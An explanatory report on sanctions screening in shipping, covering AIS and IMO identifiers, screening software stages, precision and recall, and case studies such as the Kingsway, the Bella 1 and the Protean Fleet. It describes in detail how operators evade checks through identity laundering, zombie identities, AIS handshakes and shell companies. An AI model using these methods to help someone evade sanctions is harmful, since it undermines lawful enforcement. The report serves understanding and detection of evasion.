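# Evasion of automated compliance screening, with evidence from maritime sanctions

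## How ships are screened for sanctions risk

Sanctions screening in shipping means checking ships, companies and cargoes against government rules that restrict trade with particular countries, firms and people. Banks screen before they pay for a cargo, insurers before they cover a ship, traders before they charter one, and ports before they let one in. Software does the first check, either clearing a ship, company or transaction or flagging it for a person to review.

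Much of the screening effort goes into oil shipments. Iran alone was exporting about 1.6 million barrels of crude a day by sea in early 2025, according to *Guidance for Shipping and Maritime Stakeholders* (2025), an advisory from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Operators carrying sanctioned oil still need payment, insurance and somewhere to unload, so they try to pass the checks. This is easier because much of the data the screening software uses comes from the ships themselves.

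### One voyage, three checks

From 18 to 23 October 2025, the CCH Gas, a 283-metre liquefied natural gas tanker, and another tanker, the Perle, carried out a ship-to-ship transfer off the coast of Malaysia. Such transfers, in which one ship passes cargo to another at sea, have lawful uses but can also hide where a cargo came from. The United States had already sanctioned the Perle for its association with the Russian shipping company Sovcomflot, and the Perle had loaded at a Russian terminal in February. Throughout the transfer, the CCH Gas broadcast a position elsewhere in Malaysian waters.

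Charles Cormack and Vivek Patil of SynMax, a company that sells ship tracking, reconstructed the voyage from satellite images in an article for gCaptain, a shipping news site. From mid-November to late December, they repeatedly found the ship at anchor south of Hong Kong while its signals placed it hundreds of kilometres away. They concluded only that the evidence is consistent with a cargo of sanctioned Russian gas.

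Suppose a bank, an insurer and a port each had to make a decision about this ship in November. The bank works mostly from documents. When a buyer asks it to pay under a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents the right documents), it checks the names in those documents against the sanctions lists. If the documents name the CCH Gas but not the Perle, and the CCH Gas is not on any list, the bank finds no match.

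The insurer can look up where the ship has been. *Guidance to Address Illicit Shipping and Sanctions Evasion Practices*, issued in May 2020 by the U.S. Department of State, OFAC and the U.S. Coast Guard, has a checklist for insurers that starts with long transmission gaps and unexplained detours. An insurer who looked only for gaps would have found none in this case, because the ship kept transmitting.

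Port officials can read the number on a ship's hull, go aboard and ask for the cargo papers. In the same advisory, the US agencies suggest that ports consider turning away ships with a history of manipulated signals. But ports can do this only if someone has already detected the manipulation, which in this case required satellite images.

### Where the data come from

The CCH Gas reported its position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio transponder by which a ship broadcasts its identity, position, speed and course. Governments made AIS compulsory for larger ships to prevent collisions and help rescuers. The signals are unencrypted, and anyone with a receiver can collect them, on shore or by satellite. Screening companies built their products on this public data, although the designers of AIS never meant it as evidence.

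Each broadcast carries two identifiers. The MMSI is a nine-digit radio identity that changes when the ship changes its flag (the country that registers it). The IMO number has seven digits and should stay with a ship's hull for life, whatever its name, owner or flag. It is named after the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

| Item | Who supplies it | Does the ship's own side declare it? |
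|---|---|---|
| AIS position, speed and course | The ship's transponder, through shore or satellite receivers | Yes |
| AIS destination | The crew, who type it in | Yes |
| MMSI | The flag state assigns it; the ship broadcasts it | The broadcast, yes |
| IMO number | The IMO's numbering scheme assigns it; the ship broadcasts it and shows it on the hull | The broadcast and the hull marking, yes |
| Flag | The ship claims it; the registry can confirm or deny it | The claim, yes |
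| Registered owner | The owner tells the registry; data companies copy the entry | Yes |
| Bill of lading, certificate of origin, proof of insurance | Carrier, issuing authority and insurer, usually by way of the seller or shipowner | Largely |
| Satellite image or radio detection | A satellite operator | No |

The operator has at least some control over every row except the last. A registry entry offers some protection, because the IMO's public database marks a ship's flag as "false" when a registry reports that the ship still claims the flag after being removed from the registry. The owner's name is weaker evidence. OFAC describes Iranian-linked networks in which each ship is owned by its own shell company, and each shell company is owned by a person with no public profile.

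Governments can also use Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT), which sends a ship's position to its flag state and certain other authorities every few hours. Private firms generally cannot see LRIT data, but in 2020 the US agencies suggested that shipowners and charterers use it as well as AIS. By 2025 OFAC was directing the suggestion to those with access, such as flag registries.

AIS data are messy even when no one is falsifying them. S&P Global (2025), which sells ship data, counted 573,123 different MMSIs over 30 days and could match only 17% to a ship in its database. Another 11% did not belong to ships at all. The remaining 72% were vessels without a match, many of them fishing boats, yachts and other craft that may not qualify for an IMO number, and tankers made up 1.4%. Unmatched identities are therefore common, and a screener who treated each one as suspect would have too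 many to investigate.

### What the sanctions forbid

Screeners check for different things under different sanctions rules. For Iran, they need to find out where the oil came from. US persons may not deal in Iranian petroleum or petrochemicals, and foreigners may not cause them to do so. OFAC can also sanction foreign firms that operate in Iran's oil sector or support it, and in February 2025 it used this power against brokers in Hong Kong and tanker managers in India. In April 2026 the Treasury announced further measures against Iran's oil shipping, according to the Baltic Exchange's *US OFAC issues new sanctions and advisory notice on Iranian oil products*.

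The United States forbids nearly all trade with North Korea in goods, services and technology. It also bars a foreign-owned ship from its ports if the ship visited North Korea in the previous 180 days, or transferred cargo at sea with a ship that did. United Nations resolutions require member states to prohibit insurance for North Korean-flagged ships.

The US imposed its central measure on Venezuela in January 2019, when the Treasury blocked the property of the state oil company, PDVSA, and so barred Americans from buying its crude without a licence. US forces went much further in December 2025, when they seized the tanker Skipper off the Venezuelan coast with 1.85 million barrels aboard.

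Russian oil is unusual because its price can determine whether it is lawful to carry. In 2022, the G7 countries agreed to ban shipping services for Russian oil bought above a set price, known as the price cap, according to UNN's *EU lowers price cap on Russian oil*. The cap was $60 a barrel in December 2022, and the European Union cut its own cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and $44.10 in February 2026, according to Shipping Telegraph's *EU cuts Russian crude price cap to $44.1 per barrel from February*.

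The last cut to the price cap followed a formula in the European Commission's *Average market price for Russian crude oil* (2026), which sets the cap 15% below the average market price of Russian crude. That average was $51.90 in the second half of 2025, which gives a cap of about $44.10. The cap changes only if the difference is more than 5%, and this one was over 7%.

War in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices, so the formula would have raised the oil price cap by more than $10 in July 2026. EU governments instead agreed to freeze the cap at $44.10 for a year, according to S&P Global's *EU loosens third-country Russian LNG ban, extends oil price cap in sanctions* (2026). The same sanctions package added 41 ships to the 632 already on the EU's list, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Expands Shipping and Tanker Bans in 21st Russian Sanctions Package*. Murdoch (2026) reported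 in *EU's new sanctions proposal takes aim at Russian war funding* that the Commission proposed more measures in November against the ships that carry Russian oil.

Compliance with a price cap is hard to screen because transponders and satellites do not show what a buyer paid. The International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members provide liability insurance for roughly 90% of the world's merchant tonnage, told the UK Parliament that an insurer cannot determine whether traders are complying with the cap. To judge compliance, insurers rely on what the traders declare.

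### What the US advisories ask firms to look for

The May 2020 advisory covers Iran, North Korea and Syria and describes seven practices:

- switching off AIS or falsifying what it transmits
- painting over a ship's name or IMO number
- forging cargo and ship documents
- transferring cargo between ships, especially at night or in high-risk waters
- taking indirect routes or unexplained detours
- claiming a false flag, or changing flags often
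- hiding the owner behind layers of companies

The agencies ask traders to review two years of a ship's AIS history and to include "switch-off" clauses in contracts, which let them stop dealing with a customer whose ships repeatedly stop transmitting. They also treat a price far below the market as a warning sign.

OFAC's April 2025 advisory covers only Iranian oil and is more specific. OFAC says an Iranian shipment usually involves three to five ship-to-ship transfers, and gives three changes of flag within a year as an example of too many. It warns about ships that use the IMO number of a scrapped vessel and about new, untested insurers. It suggests asking when the delivering ship's tanks were last empty. Crude from Iranian fields has a chemical signature, so OFAC also suggests testing samples of the oil, one of the few checks in either document that does not rely on someone's word.

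SynMax's gCaptain article describes the 2025 advisory as having extended responsibility for detecting evasion to insurers, banks and ports. This overstates the change, and SynMax has a commercial interest in that reading because it sells tracking. The 2020 advisory already had separate pages for insurers, port authorities and financial institutions, and it stated that it imposed no legal requirements. The 2025 advisory also mostly lists things that firms "should consider".

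Both documents are public, of course. An operator who reads that three flag changes in a year will draw attention can stop at two.

### From list match to human review

A typical screening system works in stages, although small firms may stop after the first.

Screening begins with **list matching**. The software compares the ship, its owner, its manager and the parties to the deal with the sanctions lists of the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and others. For IMO numbers, it applies a fixed rule that all seven digits must match. Names are harder to match because spellings vary and different companies can have similar names, so the software measures how similar two names are and flags any pair above a threshold. Some systems use machine learning for that comparison. The lists include only ships that a government has already identified, and better matching can't fill those gaps.

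The next stage, **behaviour scoring**, looks for unlisted ships whose behaviour suggests they should be listed. Some of the checks are again fixed rules, such as a limit on flag changes or a search for North Korean port calls in the past 180 days. Machine learning is used for patterns that are hard to write as rules. A model learns from the tracks of many ships what an ordinary voyage looks like, or what past evaders had in common, and scores new voyages on that basis. Lloyd's List Intelligence and Windward, two of the larger sellers, advertise products of this kind.

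No single behaviour is a strong sign of sanctions risk. SynMax reports more than 319,000 ship-to-ship transfers worldwide in 2025, based on AIS data. This is a company's figure, but even a tenth as many would be far too many to investigate one by one, so screening systems combine several weak signs into one score.

**Comparison with outside observations** is the stage that would have caught the CCH Gas. Optical satellites photograph ships, radar satellites pick them up through cloud and darkness, and other satellites detect their radio emissions. Machine-learning models find the ships in the images. The system then applies a largely fixed rule, checking whether there is an AIS signal at that place and time and whether it fits a ship of that size. If there is no signal, the ship may have gone dark, meaning it switched off its AIS. If a signal reports a position where no ship is detected, it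 may be self-spoofing, a ship's deliberate broadcast of a false position for itself.

Detecting a ship is much easier than identifying it. Over two years, SynMax's system recorded more than 35 million detections and matched about 11.3 million of them, a little under a third, to particular ships.

An analyst reviews what the software flags, asks for documents, looks at the ship's history and decides whether the oddities together suggest a sanctions risk. Analysts can also track a ship by its physical features. After the US Treasury sanctioned the tanker Tasca in December 2024, its AIS signal stopped and its red deck began to turn green as it was repainted. SynMax says its analysts kept track of the ship in near-daily images by recognizing its deckhouses, derrick points and pipework.

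How sure a reviewer has to be depends on what the firm or government plans to do next. OFAC applies a "reasonable cause to believe" standard when it lists a ship, while US prosecutors have to prove wilful intent. For private firms, it may depend on the wording of a contract, and two disputes had opposite outcomes.

In *Brujo Finance Company v. Sea Energy Company*, a New York arbitration, a shipowner refused to transfer gasoline to the tanker Beauty One. The customer pointed out that the tanker was not on any US sanctions list, but the owner had a tracking report showing that it had called at Venezuelan ports several times in the previous year. The arbitrators sided with the owner, whose contract let it refuse orders that could expose it to sanctions.

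JPMorgan Chase lost a similar dispute, *Kuvera Resources v. JPMorgan Chase Bank*, in Singapore's Court of Appeal. The bank had refused to pay a coal trader because a ship in the deal had once had a Syrian owner and a different name. Its contract let it refuse only if the ship was subject to sanctions. The court held that the bank had to show that the ship was still Syrian-owned at the relevant time, and that it had not done so. A risk score would not have met that requirement, though it would have been enough under the first contract.

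### Anomalies with innocent causes

Sanctions screening is meant to find ships in the shadow fleet, or dark fleet. Definitions vary, but broadly these ships carry sanctioned or price-capped cargo outside mainstream insurance and oversight. The IMO adopted a definition in a December 2023 resolution, quoted in a guide to tracking such ships by the Centre for International Law in Singapore (CIL, 2025). It covers ships "engaged in illegal operations for the purposes of circumventing sanctions", as well as those that evade safety or environmental rules, avoid insurance costs or pursue other illegal ends. A tanker that avoids insurance costs therefore belongs to the fleet even if its cargo is lawful. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, took the same broad view in IMO's *Dark fleet, decarbonization, geopolitics top maritime focus areas* (2025), where he linked the dark fleet to the older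 problem of sub-standard ships. CIL puts the fleet's size at some 600 to 1,400 ships, a wide range that reflects disagreement over which ships to count.

Under the resolution, switching off AIS marks a ship as part of this fleet only when no legitimate safety or security concern justifies it. An AIS gap alone therefore does not prove that a ship belongs to the fleet. The IMO's guidelines let a captain switch AIS off when the signal might endanger the ship. In March 2024 the US Maritime Administration strongly advised US-flagged ships to do so in the southern Red Sea, where Houthi forces were attacking merchant vessels. Following this advice created the kind of gap that another US agency tells insurers to investigate.

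Many gaps in ship-tracking data are unintentional, because transponders fail and satellites miss signals. Crews also mistype destinations and identifiers. Regional GPS interference from an outside transmitter can displace the reported positions of many ships at once.

Some deliberate gaps in transponder signals have nothing to do with sanctions. gCaptain's *When fishing boats go dark at sea, they're often committing crimes* describes a study which found that fishing vessels disabled their transponders for around 1.6 million hours a year between 2017 and 2019, roughly 6% of their activity. Some of the areas where this was most common were near illegal fishing grounds, but the researchers attributed the cluster off Alaska to crews hiding good fishing spots from competitors.

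Repeated false positions distinguish evasion from accident. SynMax followed the Reef, a tanker already under US sanctions, between Iran and Myanmar. At the start and end of each voyage, its AIS track pointed to Iraq and Bangladesh instead. A faulty transponder might misplace a ship once, but it is unlikely to do so at both ends of every trip and always in favour of a port that raises less suspicion.

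### Counting the mistakes

A **false negative** is an evasive ship or transaction that screening clears, and a **false positive** is a lawful one that it flags. Two measures summarise how often these errors happen. **Recall** is the share of evasive ships that the system flags, and **precision** is the share of flagged ships that are evasive. In the invented example below, a system screens 1,000 tankers, 50 of which are evading sanctions.

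| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Lawful | 40 (false positives) | 910 | 950 |

Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%, so half of the investigations are wasted. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch more of the ten ships that got through, but it would also hold up more lawful ships.

Precision also depends on how common evasion is. If only five of 1,000 tankers are evasive, the same system with the same error rates catches four of them and flags about 42 lawful ships, so its precision drops to around 9%. A seller who quotes precision from a test set full of known smugglers is therefore quoting a much higher figure than customers can expect in practice.

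Recall is harder to measure. A firm can follow up on the ships it flagged to find out how many were lawful, but it has no such records for the ships it cleared. The closest substitute is to check a sample of cleared ships against an independent source, such as satellite images. That estimate would still leave out evasion that satellite images can't reveal, such as forged certificates of origin.

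## Investigations of ships that changed or stole an identity

A screening firm learns little about the ships it clears, so most of what outsiders know about successful evasion comes from investigators who follow a single ship for months or years. They compare the positions it broadcasts by radio with satellite images, registry entries, company filings and photographs that ship enthusiasts post online.

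Two of the most detailed investigations come from C4ADS, a non-profit group that researches illicit networks. One of them, *Unmasked* (Boling, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), splits a ship's identity into three parts. The registered identity is the record attached to the ship's IMO number, the digital identity is what it broadcasts over AIS, and the physical identity is what a camera can see, such as paint, deck layout and length. An operator who changes only one of these creates a mismatch with the other two. One North Korean tanker had fake cargo hatches on its deck, which might fool a passing aircraft but would not change the ship's registration.

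### New names and false flags

Renaming a ship is lawful and requires little more than paint and paperwork, but it defeats only a search by name. More than 30 tankers were given the Russian names of gemstones soon after moving to the Russian flag, according to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest. A bank that compared the new names with an older sanctions list would find no match, though a search by IMO number would still find the ships.

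A false flag is cheap and defeats a check on the ship's nationality if the screener takes the flag from the ship's own broadcast or papers. Asking the registry is usually enough to expose it. After Venezuela detained the chemical tanker Four Plus, Guyana's Maritime Administration Department stated in *Fraudulently Registered Vessel Detained by Venezuelan Authorities* that the ship was not on Guyana's register and that Guyana does not offer a flag of convenience.

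Some operators don't need to lie to get a genuine flag. Atlantic Council's *The threats posed by the global shadow fleet* describes the registries of Gabon, Eswatini, the Comoros and Guinea-Bissau as so permissive that virtually any ship can join. These registries would confirm the flag if a screener called, though a careful screener might still treat it as a warning sign.

The Bella 1, a 333-metre oil tanker, changed its name and flag while US forces were chasing it across the Atlantic. The first rows of the timeline below draw on its US sanctions entry, reproduced in OpenSanctions' *BELLA 1*, and on the tracking site VesselTracker. *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructed the voyage from AIS data. The date of the Russian permission comes from Russia's own account, as NPR (2026) reported it. The ship's later history comes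 from two Maritime Executive articles, *Tanker Seized by U.S. After Weeks-Long Pursuit Lives to Sail Another Day* and *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026).

| Date | Name | MMSI | Flag claimed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Bella 1 | 352002277 | Panama | The US Treasury sanctions the ship |
| September 2025 | Bella 1 | 750350205 | Guyana | It lies at anchor in the Gulf of Oman |
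| 20 December 2025 | Bella 1 | 750350205 | Guyana | The crew refuses a US boarding and flees |
| 24 December 2025 | Marinera | Signal off | Russia | Russia grants "temporary permission" to fly its flag |
| 30 December 2025 | Marinera | 273276460 | Russia | The signal returns near the Azores |
| 7 January 2026 | Marinera | 273276460 | Russia | US forces board it in the North Atlantic |
| June 2026 | Era | Not reported | Not reported | It re-emerges under a third name |
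| 4 November 2026 | Era | Not reported | Not reported | It reportedly reaches Chattogram, Bangladesh, for scrapping, while its Russian owner contests the sale in court |

The first three digits of an MMSI denote a country, and here they matched the flags the ship claimed: 352 for Panama, 750 for Guyana and 273 for Russia. The IMO number did not change. The US sanctions entry lists it as 9230880, and The Insider's *Tanker pursued by the U.S. for two weeks switches to Russian registry* reports the same number in the Russian register. Software that matched ships by IMO number would have flagged this one at every stage of the chase.

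The Russian flag offered the Bella 1 legal protection. On the high seas, a warship may board a ship that has no nationality, but it generally needs the flag state's consent to board any other. The crew can hardly have hoped to fool screening software with the new name and flag. In *Defence Secretary statement on US interception of BELLA 1*, the UK's Defence Secretary, Healey, called the ship stateless and told Parliament that it had changed flag five times in five years and was falsely flying Guyana's when the Americans intercepted it.

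Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the Russian flag was false too. CSIS thinks the change probably broke the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which forbids ships from changing flag during a voyage without a real transfer of ownership or change of registry. McLaughlin's *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding of the* Bella 1 concludes from the public evidence that the registration was probably valid. Under international case law, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and other states can't reject a flag on the grounds that the flag state supervises its ships poorly.

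In December 2025, databases differed on which flag the *Marinera* was claiming. Tracking sites showed Guyana. gCaptain reported that the shipping database Equasis listed the flag as "unknown". A Ukrainian military intelligence entry in OpenSanctions' *MARINERA* lists the ship as sailing under Panama's flag that month. Lists of the ship's earlier names also differ. OpenSanctions includes Neofit and Timimus, while the wiki Encyc, citing the tracking site MarineTraffic, lists Yannis and Xiao Zhu Shan.

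### Numbers taken from other ships

A crew has to broadcast a different IMO number to evade a search for its ship's real one. *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (Lloyd's List Intelligence, 2026) reports that crews have used the numbers of working tankers, scrapped tankers and ships still under construction, or invented numbers. Lloyd's List Intelligence sells screening, as do S&P Global and Windward, whose figures and cases follow, so all three have a commercial reason to make the problem look large.

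A ship that takes a working ship's identification number also gains its clean record, but the real ship is usually still broadcasting. Two signals then carry the same identity, or a single track seems to jump from one sea to another. Boling and colleagues point to these traces as the weakness of simple identity theft. The theft takes little effort, but anyone who plots both signals on a map can see it.

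A zombie vessel is a working ship that uses the identity of a scrapped one, which no longer transmits a signal that could conflict with it. Over 30 days in 2025, S&P Global found 40 MMSIs broadcasting the IMO numbers of 33 ships that its records list as out of service, so some of those numbers had more than one user. In 21 cases, the broadcast name also matched the out-of-service ship's final name. A mistyped digit could explain some of the other cases.

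Breakers in Alang, India, took apart the supertanker Valentine in 2018. In late May 2025, a transponder was broadcasting the Valentine's name, MMSI, IMO number, call sign, length and breadth from an area known for ship-to-ship oil transfers. Too many details matched for this to be a typing error.

Windward, which says it coined the term "zombie vessel", describes two more cases in *The Return of the Dead*. One ship's signal stopped at the Gadani scrapyard in Pakistan in October 2021, and its identity reappeared near Iran and the United Arab Emirates in March 2025. The ship using it claimed Malta's flag, switched to that of the Comoros within days and headed for Venezuela. The other identity vanished at Gadani in June 2018 and reappeared off Malaysia in April 2023, and the ship using it did nothing suspicious at first. Windward names neither ship, which makes both cases hard for others to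 check.

Windward calls the method cheap, which is plausible because the original ship has been scrapped and nobody is left to complain. A zombie can pass a check for past offences, because the scrapped ship often had none, but it should fail a check on whether that ship still exists. S&P Global's records already listed all 33 ships as out of service, so one look-up would have caught any of them. According to Windward, however, flag registries don't always record a scrapping. S&P Global's count would also miss any zombie whose original was scrapped without being recorded.

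### How sanctioned tankers obtained clean IMO numbers

In identity laundering, the operator obtains a new, officially issued identity for a ship that is already known or sanctioned. The new IMO number appears in the official register, and the crew can broadcast it and paint it on the hull. A search for that number then finds no sanctions and a voyage history without offences, and an inspector finds that the number on the hull matches the register. Boling and colleagues identified at least 11 ships involved in such schemes.

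The first reported case involved the Xin Sheng Hai, a cargo ship that had allegedly carried North Korean coal in August and September 2017. On 14 December it stopped broadcasting its own identity, and six hours later it had become the Talent Ace, flagged in Togo, with a separate IMO number. The false registration gave the ship's true gross tonnage but a year of construction one year too early. South Korean officials detained the ship at Gunsan on 13 January 2018 and found papers on board that presented the Talent Ace as a first-time applicant for an IMO number.

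Within that month the ship got a flag, reportedly obtained classification (a safety certification), and may have had insurance from a German liability insurer. The deception therefore worked on at least some of the firms and officials whose job was to check the ship.

The oil tanker Kingsway kept operating far longer. In December 2017 the UN Security Council sanctioned it for transferring fuel to a North Korean ship at sea, which barred it from ports worldwide. In January 2018 Taiwan turned away the Kingsway and the Twins Bull, a tanker under the same management, from the port of Kaohsiung. Both ships sailed into the South China Sea and disappeared from AIS.

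Satellite images show the Kingsway and the Twins Bull at anchor off Singapore from at least February to May. In an image from 10 February, the Kingsway's grey deck is partly green. Meanwhile, two supposedly different tankers, the Alpha and the Uni Wealth, had acquired IMO numbers. Their registered owners were Chinese companies with no record of owning any other ship in the register. In July the Kingsway began to broadcast as the Alpha and the Twins Bull as the Uni Wealth. By the end of September both had green decks, probably painted by a shipyard in Batam, Indonesia.

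The operators then took a risk by swapping the two tankers' new identities at Keelung, Taiwan, between 29 October and 2 November 2018. For two days both ships broadcast the same IMO number. Boling and colleagues suspect that someone had assigned the numbers the wrong way round. The Kingsway, with a registered length of 107.2 metres, had been using the identity of a ship about five metres shorter, and the Twins Bull had been using that of a ship about six metres longer than itself. After the swap, each tanker's length closely matched its new identity.

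The Kingsway resumed operating and sailed near known smuggling areas without broadcasting its position. Satellite images appear to show it making several transfers at sea. In January 2021 it anchored at Kaohsiung, the port that had expelled it three years earlier. South Korean authorities boarded it at Busan in May 2021, when it came in for a crew change. The identification number painted on the ship was 8528864, which belonged to the Uni Wealth registration, instead of its own number, 9191773.

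### The registration step that failed

The fraud succeeded at the application for an IMO number. IHS Markit, a British company, was then issuing the numbers on the IMO's behalf. According to Boling and colleagues, the process failed to confirm that the ship was real, that it had never had a number before, or that its papers were true. They don't know what the operators submitted, because applications are not public. They raise the possibility that the operators passed off the tankers as Chinese coastal vessels, which need no IMO number until they start to sail abroad. In that case, applications for first numbers for two older tankers would not have looked strange.

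Applicants also apparently faced no penalty for leaving parts of the form blank. Many entries lacked a ship's dimensions, which analysts use to match a ship to a satellite image. Boling and colleagues recommend requiring the ship's engine number, which is harder to change than paint, and photographs from all sides. They also want the register to confirm certificates with the bodies that supposedly issued them. These measures would make fraud harder, though a determined operator could still send photographs of a disguised ship.

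Another tanker, the Subblic, achieved the same result using a second ship. In February 2018 a Japanese surveillance aircraft photographed it beside a North Korean tanker, and after the pictures appeared in the press it never broadcast its own identity again. Meanwhile, the Smooth Sea 28, a Thai tanker built in 1986 with no known offences, was in Bangkok, partway through a 20-month rebuild that gave it an entirely new deck. In September 2018 it sailed to a shipyard in Fujian, China. Within days of its arrival, according to shipping records, the yard launched a new tanker of similar size, the Smooth Sea 22.

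Boling and colleagues concluded that the Smooth Sea 22, which was presented as a new tanker, was the Smooth Sea 28 under another identity. On 2 January 2019, the Smooth Sea 28 left the shipyard and its signal stopped. Three minutes later and about 300 metres away, the Smooth Sea 22 broadcast for the first time. An inspector on board could have seen that the ship was more than 30 years old.

The switch left the Smooth Sea 28's original number registered, clean and unused. In March 2019 a company called Milyan R, whose only other ship was the Subblic, bought the Smooth Sea 28 on paper, by then renamed the Hai Zhou 168. By May, satellite images showed the Subblic, now with an orange deck, broadcasting as the Hai Zhou 168. The Subblic reportedly delivered oil to North Korea at least 17 times in 2019 and 2020. Another tanker linked to North Korea used the Hai Zhou 168 identity off Taiwan in May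 2020, so the operators seem to have shared it.

Using a second ship makes the fraud harder to find. An investigator who looked up the Hai Zhou 168 would see a genuine ship with decades of history, because the false registration belonged to a different hull.

Boling and colleagues don't say how much these identity changes cost, but they took a long time. The Kingsway spent about six months off the market before it had a new identity, and the Smooth Sea 28 spent well over a year and a half in a yard. The operators also needed cooperative shipyards and people who could get false documents past the register. In return, the Kingsway operated for nearly three years, and its customers could plausibly say that they had checked the ship and found nothing.

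The investigators had to combine several records to expose these ships. AIS histories showed that one identity stopped transmitting shortly before another appeared nearby. Satellite images then showed the same hull before and after the change, in different paint. Ownership records linked the Subblic to its borrowed name. The register did detect one of the frauds in May 2020, when it changed the status of the number that the Twins Bull was using to "never existed", but by then the ship had sailed under false identities for almost two years.

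*Vessel identity laundering*, published by the trade finance magazine GTR, reports the IMO as saying that its legal committee was already working on fraudulent registration. The IMO asked for reports of specific practices to come through a member state or an accredited non-governmental organisation.

### The Protean Fleet and its handshakes

C4ADS's second study, *Oil and Water*, follows a network that relied on many ships working together. Boling, Choy and Garcia (2025) began with one tanker, the Monoceros, traced the owners of the ships it met, and identified 56 tankers, which they named the Protean Fleet. By early 2022 the network had at least 25 of these tankers, carrying Iranian and Venezuelan crude, so it was ready to carry Russian oil as soon as sanctions followed the invasion of Ukraine. They estimate that the fleet has moved at least 405 million barrels of oil from Iran, Venezuela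 and Russia to China and India since July 2019.

Most of the fleet's ships pass cargo to each other in the crowded waters east of the Strait of Malacca. A transfer between two supertankers can take three days, and a gap that long in a ship's track attracts attention. To avoid this, the fleet uses a manoeuvre that Boling and colleagues call an "AIS handshake".

In a handshake, one tanker temporarily borrows another's identity to hide an oil transfer. Suppose tanker A is going to transfer its oil to tanker C. A stops broadcasting. A few miles away, tanker B also goes silent, and a few hours later it starts broadcasting A's identity. On a tracking screen, A seems to disappear briefly and then continue loitering nearby, but it is actually alongside C, transferring the oil. B returns to its own identity after a few hours to a day. When the transfer is over, A resumes broadcasting and C leaves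 with the oil. The Kingsway and the Twins Bull, by contrast, exchanged identities permanently at Keelung.

In December 2022 the Monoceros took on Iranian oil from the tanker Freya. Satellite images and AIS data suggest that two other ships, the Scorpius and the Fiona II, broadcast the Monoceros's identity during the transfer.

A handshake defeats any rule that flags only long gaps, because it breaks one long gap into short ones. The operator needs a second tanker and careful timing, which is easier for a network that controls 56 ships than for an owner with one. The stand-in's own track still has a gap, however. A screener who looked at neighbouring ships together could notice that one stopped transmitting just before another reappeared, and a satellite image of the spot would show the wrong ship.

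The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said in The i Paper's *The imitation game* (September 2026) that AIS manipulation had increased north of Scotland and west of Ireland, as shadow fleet tankers avoided the English Channel.

### Owners and papers

On paper, the Protean tankers had few connections to one another. Boling and colleagues counted at least 117 shell companies and 74 individuals linked to the 56 ships. The registered owners were companies in Hong Kong, the Marshall Islands and the Cayman Islands. One company was called Kat Dennings Ltd, after the American actress. The companies' directors were Chinese citizens with almost no online presence, although some supposedly owned tankers worth tens of millions of dollars.

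This arrangement defeats a check on the owner's name, since a new company has no history and isn't on any list. When a government sanctions one company, the others keep operating. The companies are cheap to set up. The ships cost the network more than $1 billion, but they make money as tankers, so little of that sum is a cost of evasion.

Mortgage documents, which shipowners file with the flag registry, exposed the network. Of the 56 tankers, 52 had been registered in Panama, and in the mortgage documents filed there, 45 directors and companies that seemed unconnected listed the same few phone numbers and email addresses. Three separate datasets linked one of the phone numbers to a person whom OFAC sanctioned in 2019 for transporting Iranian petroleum. Boling and colleagues could not establish whether that person still controls the number. They also found that 24 of the fleet's management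 companies listed the same office building in Dalian, China.

The lenders were as obscure as the owners. Three companies in the British Virgin Islands, run by three Swiss directors, held mortgages worth more than $750 million on 24 of the ships. On average the mortgages exceeded the ships' sale prices by about a third. A former director told the investigators that no money had changed hands and that the mortgages served as security for oil trades. But some of the mortgage documents specified interest of 2% to 7%, which doesn't fit that account.

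The same person recalled seeing only two oil contracts, one for a Malaysian blend and one for Iraqi crude. Customer checks before each mortgage had raised no concerns. Cargo data suggest that the fleet carried oil almost exclusively from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. If so, either the contracts misstated the origin of the oil or they covered unusual voyages. The former director cited Swiss privacy law and gave the investigators no documents that could show which was true.

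Forged papers are often hard to study because they usually sit in private files. They defeat the checks that banks rely on most, although asking the supposed issuer can expose them. Investigators found false papers aboard the Talent Ace because South Korea had detained it. For the Kingsway and the Smooth Sea 22, they inferred forgery because the register had accepted ships that did not exist. Cases like these don't show how much a good forgery costs or what share of forgeries banks notice.

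Boling and colleagues judged that the network was still largely operational after it was exposed, even though OFAC had sanctioned 43 of the 56 tankers by May 2025, one ship or company at a time.

### Ships that nobody caught

These investigations are strong evidence that the methods work. Doubts about the missing documents don't change the fact that a sanctioned tanker returned to the port that had expelled it. But the investigations don't reliably show how often the methods work, because investigators mostly start with ships that someone already suspects. The UN had listed the Kingsway, and a Japanese aircraft had photographed the Subblic. A laundered tanker that never aroused suspicion would be unlikely to appear in a C4ADS study, so dividing the 11 known ships by the roughly 60,000 in world trade would not give a useful estimate of how common laundering is.

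The operators' mistakes also shaped what investigators found. Two tankers broadcast the same IMO number for two days, and dozens of supposedly unrelated parties gave the same phone numbers. More careful operators would have left neither clue, so the published cases may make evaders look clumsier than they are. But the published cases also leave out many clumsy evaders, because those caught early rarely get a long report. Boling and colleagues note that authorities quickly caught many of the newcomers who used crude methods to try to move Russian oil after 2022.

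It is similarly hard to generalise about how long false identities last. The false identity lasted one month for the Talent Ace, about 22 months for the Twins Bull and about 34 months for the Kingsway. The average of the three would probably underestimate the average for all laundered ships, because it excludes any that are still sailing undetected.

The size of even a known network depends on the investigators' criteria for including ships. Boling and colleagues left out ships that traded with the Protean Fleet or shared its lenders but did not meet the other criteria, so their count of 56 ships may be too low. They put the fleet at 5% to 10% of the global dark fleet, which assumes a total of 500 to 1,000 ships. The share would be 4% if the total were 1,400, the upper estimate from the Centre for International Law.

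The C4ADS studies are also not fully independent of the companies that sell screening. Both used AIS data from Windward, and the 2025 study took its cargo volumes from Kpler, another data company. Satellite images and official filings provide a separate check on where a ship was and who claimed to own it, but there are fewer sources to check the cargo volumes against.

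## Fleet-wide studies of ships that hide or falsify their position

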